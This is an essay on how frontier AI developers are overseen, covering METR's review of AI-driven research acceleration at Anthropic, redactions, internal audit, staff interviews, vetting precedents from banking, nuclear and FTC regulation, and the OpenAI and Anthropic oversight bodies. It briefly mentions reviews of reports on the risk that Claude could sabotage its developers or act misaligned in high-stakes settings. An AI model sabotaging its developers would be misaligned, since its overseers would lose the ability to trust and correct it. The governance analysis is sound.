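Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, much better access in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up its research as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews.

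According to METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR received data on several stages of training, the computing power each one used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models for this assessment.

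METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate from benchmark evidence alone was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

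Access to several kinds of evidence helped METR avoid some mistakes. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A committee that saw only these polls might have overreacted. METR treated them as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and may learn nothing from the results.

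#### What the public summary left out

Anthropic had published a report on the same risk in August. In the public version, according to Brinsa, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

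The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the line. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the factor as about two than as less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

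Anthropic's directors could presumably have read the private version. But directors who rely on a summary from managers face the same danger as the public, because someone tidying the text can change "plausibly above the limit" to "below the limit" without meaning to mislead.

#### What METR could not publish

METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. As Mowshowitz points out, the missing material included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which readers would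 need to judge how long the trend could last.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports show that the terms of access vary even between one company and one evaluator. In 2025, METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Claude would sabotage its developers, along with other material, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it made no redactions.

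Limited access doesn't always prevent useful criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A survey of staff was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. A reviewer could have seen this from the survey's design alone. But METR needed internal data to estimate the acceleration itself, and a reviewer who can only criticise a company's argument may be unable to tell whether the conclusion is right anyway.

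In October Anthropic went further and began giving METR "employee-like access", as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

All of this is voluntary. A month earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A company can be unusually open with one evaluator while refusing access to another, and it can later reverse either decision.

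### Internal audit

A board can't bring in an outside team for 11 weeks whenever it has a question. Most listed companies have internal auditors for this, employees who check whether the company manages its risks properly and report to the board instead of to senior managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) made an early case for having them in AI companies.

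Schuett uses a common scheme called the three lines, in which internal audit, the third line, checks both the people who build and sell the product and the risk specialists who challenge them. At an AI company, an internal auditor might discover that a team had skipped a required test or that the board's risk report was out of date. Employees could also bring the auditor concerns they didn't dare raise with their managers.

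Policymakers have since taken up parts of the idea. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for internal assurance. The White House Accord's internal checking team has a similar task.

Internal audit has a mixed record elsewhere. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but warns that it slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only as well as its auditors can spot bad practices. The auditors at Davis-Besse fell short on at least the last point. Examiners criticised Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit and its board on the same day in May 2022.

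An AI committee can reduce these dangers by choosing the head of internal audit, setting their pay and approving any dismissal. The audit team needs at least one person who can rerun a safety test, because an auditor trained only in accounting may confirm that a test took place without noticing that it tested the wrong thing.

### Talking to staff

The engineer who ran a test often knows what is wrong with it before anyone writes the report, so a committee should be able to speak to any employee without a manager present. The company should promise in writing not to punish employees for these conversations. Whistleblower laws add some protection, but employees usually have to rely on them only after the company has retaliated.

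A hotline by itself won't reach most people, because calling it feels like making an accusation, and in a team of six, managers can often guess who called. Routine interviews are safer. If the committee's staff choose ten people at random before every release and ask each what worries them about it, speaking to the committee doesn't single anyone out. The staff can add two or three people they particularly want to hear from without revealing why.

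These interviews would have been easy to arrange at OpenAI in 2023. A senior executive there passed her evidence to a colleague, who sent it by disappearing email. This suggests that the company lacked a channel its staff trusted.

### A specification for release decisions

The following minimum would apply to a committee that must approve or refuse a new frontier model. The numbers are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose somewhat different ones.

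| What the committee needs | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Documents | Full reports on capabilities, safeguards, alignment and security, and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable; a log of every test, including those that staff abandoned; incident reports; written objections from staff; outside evaluators' reports without redactions |
| Timing | The test plan before testing starts; results as they arrive; the complete set 15 working days before the vote |
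| Form | A short summary of each report, plus raw results and transcripts from which the committee's staff can choose their own samples |
| People | Any employee, contractor or outside evaluator, with no manager present |
| Outside tests | A yearly budget of money and computing power that the chair can spend without managers' consent |
| Refusals | A written reason to the whole board within two working days, and no approval while the dispute lasts |

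Overseers need the full log of tests because a company can run 20 tests and report only the best 15 without misstating any result. They also need staff objections, because a final report usually contains only the view that prevailed.

Fifteen working days are enough only if the committee's staff have followed the model since training. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or more than five weeks for a team of five. If that team first saw the evidence three weeks before the vote, it would have to skip almost half the work. Managers should also tell the committee about any change to the model or its safeguards after the tests, and the 15 days should start again if the change could alter the result. An urgent fix that only restricts a model further shouldn't have to wait.

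"Release" should include the day most employees can start using a model. METR found that date especially useful because it let METR place models that Anthropic never sold on the same timeline as those it did sell. If a committee waits for the public launch, the model may already have been helping to build its successor for months.

Few committee members will read raw transcripts at length, and they don't need to. Suppose the company's scoring software has marked one transcript in ten wrongly. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains at least one error is

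1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

One person can read 30 transcripts in a day or two. The committee's staff have to choose the transcripts themselves, at random. If managers choose them, the committee sees only what managers want to show it, as with a summary.

The committee's budget should cover repeating the most important test before each release. If that takes ten specialists one month at $40,000 each, plus $600,000 of computing, the total is $1 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. The company should also reserve computing time for the committee in advance. Otherwise managers could approve the spending but then say that no machines are free until after the launch.

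This might be more material than a committee can read. Its members should start with the summaries and their staff's list of doubts, and go to the raw results only where the two conflict. A director without staff would struggle to use these rights, which is another reason to provide staff.

### Secrecy and security

Companies object that their training methods are worth billions of dollars and that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. That is a good argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against showing everything to a committee whose members owe the company confidentiality and own no shares in its rivals. Outside evaluators are a harder case, since METR, for example, has worked with several competing developers, but contracts can restrict what information its staff take with them.

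An exchange of letters in Britain shows how the question of whether to publish material gets mixed up with whether to share it with overseers in confidence. In November 2026 the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), writing for the company on 4 December, refused, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case for withholding the material from publication didn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

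Byrne has the stronger argument in principle, but a parliamentary committee differs from a board committee in that its members are politicians with many other duties and have no contract with Anthropic. Letting members consult the report in a reading room, without keeping a copy, would meet much of the company's concern.

The public also has an interest in seeing the evidence itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on the opaque judgement of a few evaluators, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for a simple pass-or-fail verdict. Other researchers need to see the evidence to find out which methods work, which is a reason to publish as much as possible after a decision. In the meantime, a company should at least list what it has withheld and let the evaluator state, as METR did,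 which conclusions depend on the withheld material.

Security is the more serious objection, because some evidence would be dangerous in the wrong hands, whoever owned it. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

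The added risk from a committee is easy to exaggerate. If 300 employees can already read a safety report, five members and five staff add about 3% to the number of readers. They can read it on company machines in a company office, as METR's staff now can at Anthropic, so no copy leaves the building. Overseers almost never need the model weights, whose theft would do the most damage, because they can query the model through the same interface that employees use.

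A few details, such as the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous, should go only to people who need them. One committee member with the right expertise and one of the committee's staff could read these passages and tell the other members whether they change the conclusion. The company can propose which passages to restrict, but the chair should decide, since managers will otherwise be tempted to restrict whatever embarrasses them.

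## How standards for overseers are enforced

Rules about who may sit on an oversight committee, like the committee's right to see test results, have little effect if managers can ignore them without penalty. AI laws include almost none of the enforcement methods used in other industries, where regulators can vet or remove overseers, companies may have to publish facts about them, and courts can approve new requirements after something has gone wrong.

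### Vetting by banking supervisors

Large euro-area banks must notify the ECB of each new director. The ECB received 1,672 such cases in 2025, some of them for senior staff. It had concerns in about 41% of its assessments, most often about time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. But it attached conditions or other terms, such as required training, to only 9% of its decisions, down from 14.5% the year before. Banks tend to withdraw an application if the ECB signals that it will refuse the candidate, and they did so 30 times.

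In Britain, banks need approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to appoint top executives and the chairs of the board and its main committees, but not other outside directors. According to its *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026), the PRA closed 1,250 applications for approval in the year to February 2026 and refused none. Firms withdrew 31 applications. Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers many more firms. The FCA's *Theme 1* reports that 92% of 6,780 applications in an earlier period succeeded. Most of the rest were also withdrawn.

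A firm that expects a refusal can withdraw quietly, and nobody counts the candidates it never put forward, so zero refusals don't prove that the PRA accepts everyone. The figures also can't show that vetting works. The PRA's withdrawal rate fell from 5.4% to 2.5% in a year, and the UK government recorded that the PRA's chief executive told a minister the median decision time had fallen from 59 days to 30. Firms may be proposing better people, or the PRA may have become more efficient or less demanding.

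Vetting can fail badly, as it did with Paul Flowers. In 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's banking supervisor, approved him as chair of the Co-operative Bank after an interview of about 90 minutes. Flowers was a Methodist minister and local councillor who had worked in a bank for a few years as a young man. A senior supervisor later told members of parliament that the authority had thought Flowers could manage a varied board, and had wanted two deputy chairs with financial experience to make up for his lack of it.

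In 2013 the Co-operative Bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital, largely because of bad loans from a building society it had taken over before Paul Flowers became chair. When a parliamentary committee asked Flowers that November how large the bank's assets were, he said £3 billion. The correct figure was £47 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority banned him from the industry in 2018, nearly five years after he had resigned, for personal misconduct, not incompetence.

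The supervisor had the power to refuse Flowers and knew far more about banking than any government body yet knows about frontier AI. But it wrongly treated the board's collective competence as a reason not to require much competence of the chair himself.

### Personal accountability

Since 2016 Britain has also made senior managers personally answerable for named parts of a bank's business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can penalise the responsible manager if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

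In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on assurances from the main supplier, a sister company of TSB, without properly checking that the supplier was ready to run the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

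Abarca was a manager, but the same duty covers the chair of a bank's risk committee. A similar duty at an AI company would give a committee chair a personal reason to ask for the raw results when an engineer says a filter has been thoroughly tested. It might also put off good candidates. Several financial firms told the government that the British regime deters international recruits, particularly Americans, and AI companies have few independent experts to choose from.

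Britain is loosening the regime. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to let firms appoint some senior managers after their own check and then only notify the regulator. Regulators would have two months instead of three to decide the remaining cases. The government wants to halve the regime's burden, which it considers a drag on growth. A minority of those it consulted warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their headquarters.

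British regulators can already approve a manager for a limited time or on conditions, but they rarely do so because it requires a formal warning notice that can stigmatise the candidate. One planned change would let firms request such an approval themselves. This would be useful in AI, where a company could appoint a former employee to an oversight role on condition that she sells her shares within six months.

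### The nuclear regulator's right to object

In Britain, a nuclear operator appoints the members of its nuclear safety committee and sends their details to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR doesn't approve members in advance, but if it disagrees with an appointment, the member has to leave.

Under the ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, committee members are not independent if they benefit from the operator in any way beyond their fees. This rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. A retired employee can count as independent, but can't be the only independent member.

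ONR must also approve the committee's terms of reference before the committee can be formed. Its staff recommended approval for the new Sizewell C plant in July 2025, for reasons set out in ONR (2025). The operator must send ONR full minutes within 14 days of each meeting. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why.

The duty to report rejected advice is probably the most valuable of these powers. The committee is advisory, so managers can overrule it, but not without the regulator finding out. The duty also creates little work for ONR, which only has to read the explanation. Most AI oversight bodies could adopt the same rule if someone outside the company could receive the reports.

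### Disclosing directors' expertise

A company that has to describe its overseers in public may choose them more carefully, even if no official can reject them. In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose which of their directors, if any, had expertise in cybersecurity. The proposal listed signs of expertise, such as past jobs and certifications, but didn't define it. Under the proposal, directors identified as experts would not take on extra legal liability.

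Investors who supported the idea wanted the information to help them vote on directors. Opponents replied that directors need broad skills to oversee many kinds of risk, and that companies would feel pressure to recruit experts who were in short supply. Some feared that companies would spend money on an expert director instead of their defences, or that foreign governments would target the directors that companies named.

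The SEC (2023) dropped the proposal from its final rule because it was persuaded that managers do most of the designing of cybersecurity, and that directors with broad skills often oversee them well "without specific subject matter expertise". Companies still have to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what expertise the responsible managers have. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw wrote in a statement published by the SEC that it should keep considering disclosure of directors' expertise, which a bipartisan group of senators had supported.

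The SEC's reasoning is weaker for frontier AI. Companies are usually the victims of cyberattacks, and their shareholders bear much of the loss, whereas an AI developer builds the source of the danger and outsiders could bear most of the harm. The proposal would also have required little, since a company with no expert could have left the section blank. But disclosed cybersecurity expertise on S&P 500 boards has grown quickly without the rule, so investors and publicity may have achieved some of what the SEC wanted.

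Disclosure can become a formality, as it did under an older American rule. Since 2003, listed companies have had to say whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition centred on accounting, but after companies objected, it widened this to include people who had supervised accountants, so a former chief executive can qualify. Almost every large company now names an expert, so investors learn little from the disclosure. A useful AI disclosure would describe what each member has done, for example "ran penetration tests for eight years", and let readers judge whether the member is qualified.

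### The Facebook privacy order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had misled users about their privacy. The accompanying 20-year order (FTC, 2019) also changed how the company's board worked.

Facebook (now Meta) had to set up a privacy committee made up entirely of independent directors. Each member had to be able to understand compliance programmes and privacy policies and have any other experience the job reasonably required, which amounts to technical literacy at most. A separate committee of independent directors decides who meets the standard, and the board can't appoint or remove a privacy committee member without that committee's recommendation. Facebook also changed its charter so that removing a member from the board over their good-faith work on the privacy committee takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief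 executive, controlled more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he couldn't reach that threshold alone.

The FTC vets Facebook's outside assessor more closely than it vets the privacy committee. Facebook chooses the assessor, but both the committee and an FTC official must approve them, and removing them requires the agreement of a majority of the committee. The assessor's findings can't rest mainly on what managers say. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present, and can't withhold documents from the FTC by claiming they are confidential.

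*How Facebook's $5-Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance Expectations* (Parker, 2019) reports that two of the five FTC commissioners dissented strongly from the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that the order did not change the business model that gave Facebook a reason to collect so much data. A court put the order into effect in April 2020, according to the FTC.

Protti (2021), then Facebook's chief privacy officer, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. MLex reported in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* that the public could see only a redacted version of the first assessment, by the consultancy Protiviti.

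In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, citing several gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had identified. It proposed to stop Meta from making money from young people's data and to limit its use of facial recognition. Meta sued to block the case, but a judge refused to block it, The Record reported. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) then rejected Meta's argument that the agency had no power to reopen the order.

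The assessor found problems and reported them to somebody with power over the company, as an outside auditor should. The privacy committee's effect is much harder to judge because its meetings are private. The order also took effect only after years of complaints about Facebook's use of data, and an AI company might not get a second chance of that kind.

### The Boeing ruling and settlement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to monitor safety.

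The directors' duty to monitor comes from a 1996 Delaware case called *Caremark*. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject, had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it, and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The shareholders had obtained board records before they sued, and what was missing from the minutes helped their case.

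The directors settled two months later. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors on its board. It also had to separate the roles of chair and chief executive and create an ombudsperson for employees who certify aircraft on the government's behalf.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not replaced them. Federal investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in its factory. One accident doesn't prove that the new directors achieved nothing, and a board is far removed from individual repairs. But the settlement listed alternative qualifications for directors, so someone who had run an aerospace business could fill a seat without ever having investigated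 a safety failure.

Shareholders brought similar claims against Meta's directors over the company's privacy scandals. The case was the first *Caremark* case to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), and it settled on the second day. Hals reported for Reuters that shareholders had once sought $8 billion, and that the board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct and whistleblower protection.

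The duty to monitor applies to the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI too, and a court would probably count dangerous model behaviour among their companies' central risks. A board can largely meet the duty by setting up a safety committee that meets and keeps minutes. The court won't ask whether the committee's members could have found the flaw in a filter test. Any money recovered also goes to the company for its losses, not to the people a model has harmed.

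### What current AI rules require

| Rule | Operative words | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Resources "appropriate to the systemic risks"; "adequately qualified" outside evaluators | Any test of board members' knowledge or outside ties |
| California's SB 53 | "Instituting internal governance practices" | Who oversees, what they must know and what they may see |
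| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | The same, although a new state office will supervise developers |

The EU code, published in July 2025, is the most detailed. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks and for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that their safeguards are adequate. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This comes close to giving them a right to information, but the company decides how much is enough.

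The code is stricter about outside evaluators, who need both technical skill and knowledge of the field they are testing. A company can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the law behind the code up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

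California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and their use of outside assessors. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A company could therefore make its overseer standards legally binding by writing them into the framework. But this would expose it to fines that a competitor with a vaguer framework would avoid, so most companies have good reason to commit to little.

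New York's amended act takes effect in January 2027. It places the new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already vets people who run banks and insurers, but it doesn't give the office the power to vet AI companies' directors.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in June 2025, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor would have to use people with expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of models. In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models but would set no standard for the companies' own overseers. Both bills lapse around the new year unless legislators pass them first.

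Neither the White House Accord nor any of these laws or bills sets a minimum level of competence for a board's safety committee or specifies which financial ties disqualify a member.

### The case for vetting AI overseers

Without outside vetting, the people who choose a committee also decide whether its members are good enough. An outside authority has less reason to overlook a friend's shareholding, and it can demand documents that a nominating committee might be embarrassed to ask for. These checks do seem to find problems, since the ECB reported concerns about two in five candidates whose banks had already judged them suitable.

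The danger of box-ticking is greatest for competence. An authority assessing hundreds of candidates will look for things it can count, such as years of service or certificates, and companies will soon learn to nominate people who have them. An AI regulator would have far fewer candidates. If six companies each had a committee of five, the regulator would have only 30 people to assess and could give each of them the practical exercise with planted flaws described earlier.

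Delay is a more serious objection to vetting in AI than in banking. The ECB takes 113 days on average, which is about as long as METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. Vetting can be faster, though. The PRA's *Authorisations Performance Report* gives a median of 29 days for senior managers in spring 2026, excluding time spent waiting for firms to answer questions. ONR's method avoids the wait by letting the member start work and having the regulator object later if necessary. That is riskier in AI, since a member with a serious conflict could read confidential results before anyone objects. A company could have a member's financial ties checked before they start work and their competence afterwards.

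Critics of government worry most about political control, with some reason. An administration that wanted faster releases could reject every candidate with a high estimate of AI risk, and one that wanted to punish a company could leave that company's overseer seats empty. Independent agencies offer less protection from this than they once did. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two of the five commissioners named on the FTC's 2024 decision about Meta.

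A narrow power would be harder to abuse. The authority could reject a candidate only on published grounds, such as holding undisclosed shares or failing the practical exercise, and it would have to give written reasons that a court could review. It could not reject candidates for their general opinions about AI risk. If the authority missed its deadline, the appointment would stand.

It is less clear who could do the job. The US government's model-testing body, CAISI, knows the technology but has no licensing power, and it competes with the companies for the same few specialists. New York's financial regulator knows how to investigate a director's finances but not how to judge a machine-learning researcher's competence. Baig and colleagues found that AI safety researchers often disagree about the quality of research proposals, so even a panel of specialists would struggle to rank good candidates.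 The panel could still reject candidates who make basic errors, such as treating 300 clean tests as proof that a filter never fails.

Financial ties are easier to check than competence, because verifying a shareholding takes no knowledge of AI. A regulator could start checking them now, before anyone has worked out how to examine competence.

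## How AI companies' oversight bodies measure up

No authority vets the people who oversee frontier AI, so their quality depends on what each company has set up. OpenAI and Anthropic had oversight bodies long before the White House Accord and have published a fair amount about them. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have described much less. The Accord's board committees aim to meet by the end of January. To protect the public, a body needs members who understand the evidence, have no serious conflicts of interest, can see the full test results and can stop a model.

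### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members. The chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left.

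Those five would cover most of the fields a safety committee needs. Kolter and Christiano can judge evidence about machine learning and should be comfortable with the statistics. Nakasone knows security, and Seligman knows law. Nobody is a biologist, although biological weapons are among the main dangers OpenAI tests for.

Several members have ties that could create conflicts of interest. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for weaknesses and works for AI developers. If OpenAI relied on Gray Swan's tests for a release, someone else should chair the discussion. D'Angelo's company runs Poe, an app that gives users access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, as the OpenAI Foundation notes, helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He may have to judge safeguards that build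 on his own work. Recusal can deal with each of these ties, but if Kolter and Christiano both stepped aside, the committee would have no machine-learning specialist.

The committee's overlap with the company's board is harder to manage. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that all the members except Kolter were also company directors. If that is still true, company directors hold three of the five votes. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

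### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose that restructuring. They used their leverage to obtain commitments about the committee as well as the promise that safety decisions would ignore shareholders' financial interests. Under the terms that Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware agreed with the company:

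- The committee remains part of the foundation, and its chair stays off the company's board.
- The committee can order changes to safety measures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives its information about safety decisions.
- By October 2026 the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who were not on the company's board.
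- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to governance.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But a company can quietly withdraw a power it gave its own committee, and OpenAI would now have to explain such a change to two state officials. The power to halt a model even if it meets the thresholds is especially useful, because the thresholds may be wrong.

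The limit on shared directors is weak, since all but two of the foundation's directors can still sit on both boards. Christiano, who was appointed about a month before the deadline, appears to be the second director who sits only on the foundation's board.

The terms on information favour the chair, who receives what the company's directors receive, usually material prepared by managers. In 2024 OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases and that members would regularly talk to the safety teams. A briefing doesn't entitle members to raw test results, and those terms don't give the committee its own staff. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people.

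### A veto is weaker than an approval

Under OpenAI's safety framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but not every release needs its approval.

Suppose managers finish the safety report on a Friday evening and plan to launch on Monday. If the launch needs the committee's approval, managers must wait until members have read the report, so finishing it late delays the launch. If the committee has only a veto, the launch goes ahead unless members read the report, agree that something is wrong and act over the weekend, so finishing it late saves managers trouble.

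The committee reviewed the safety tests of the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model. In November 2025 Kolter said the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until particular safeguards were in place. He wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Secrecy makes sense while a release is pending, but it is harder to justify a year later. The committee could publish how many releases it had reviewed, delayed or changed, without naming the models. It could do the same for OpenAI's 2026 testing incidents, since its powers also cover safety procedures. Otherwise the public can't tell whether the committee has found every release satisfactory or has objected without effect.

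### Anthropic's trust and board

At Anthropic, the outside check on management begins with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock with no economic value, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders control the other three seats through a company they own. That company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of those three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its public share sale. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect anyone the founders oppose.

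The trust's four seats out of seven give it a majority only if it fills them. Jay Kreps, one of its appointees, left the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the rules in force before the share sale let the chief executive break a tie. If the trust's three directors had tried to stop a release that summer and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie in favour of the release. The trust could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director.

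The trust has had trouble filling its own seats too. It was designed to have five trustees, but appears to have had at least one vacancy since Jason Matheny left in December 2023. By October 2026, the only one of the original five still serving was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity.

#### The trustees

Anthropic says its trustees are meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Shah knows social enterprise, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. The other two trustees joined in 2026. None of the four is a career AI safety researcher, and the trust has lacked one since Christiano resigned in 2024.

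Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel prize for research on banks and financial crises. He has seen a complicated system fail in ways that many of its supervisors, including the Federal Reserve, had not expected, and he knows how private companies can leave the public to pay for their risks. This experience would help him ask who would bear the losses from an AI accident, but it doesn't qualify him to judge a test of a model's hacking ability.

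Anthropic says Bernanke will also contribute to its economic research. That is probably harmless, since research on jobs has little to do with whether a model is too dangerous to release. But if the trust ever had to judge that research, he would be assessing work he had helped shape.

The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he advises the US government on defence and technology and has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Experimental physicists spend much of their time checking whether a striking result is real or comes from a fault in the measurement. Overseers need the same habit when they read AI safety tests, so Stubbs is probably the trustee best prepared to question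 those tests.

A trust that mainly chooses directors needs less technical knowledge than a committee that reviews models, but it needs enough to recognise a good candidate. None of the three directors the trust had on the board in October was an AI safety specialist.

#### From trustee to executive

The trust's ban on owning Anthropic shares is among the strictest financial rules for any AI overseer, but it ends when a trustee leaves.

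Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who had helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI, became a trustee in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) then described the trust as an independent body. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Even if he never thought about such a job as a trustee, his successors now know they could get one. A trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason to stay on good terms with managers, even if trustees are strictly banned from owning shares. The trust evidently has no effective cooling-off rule to prevent such moves.

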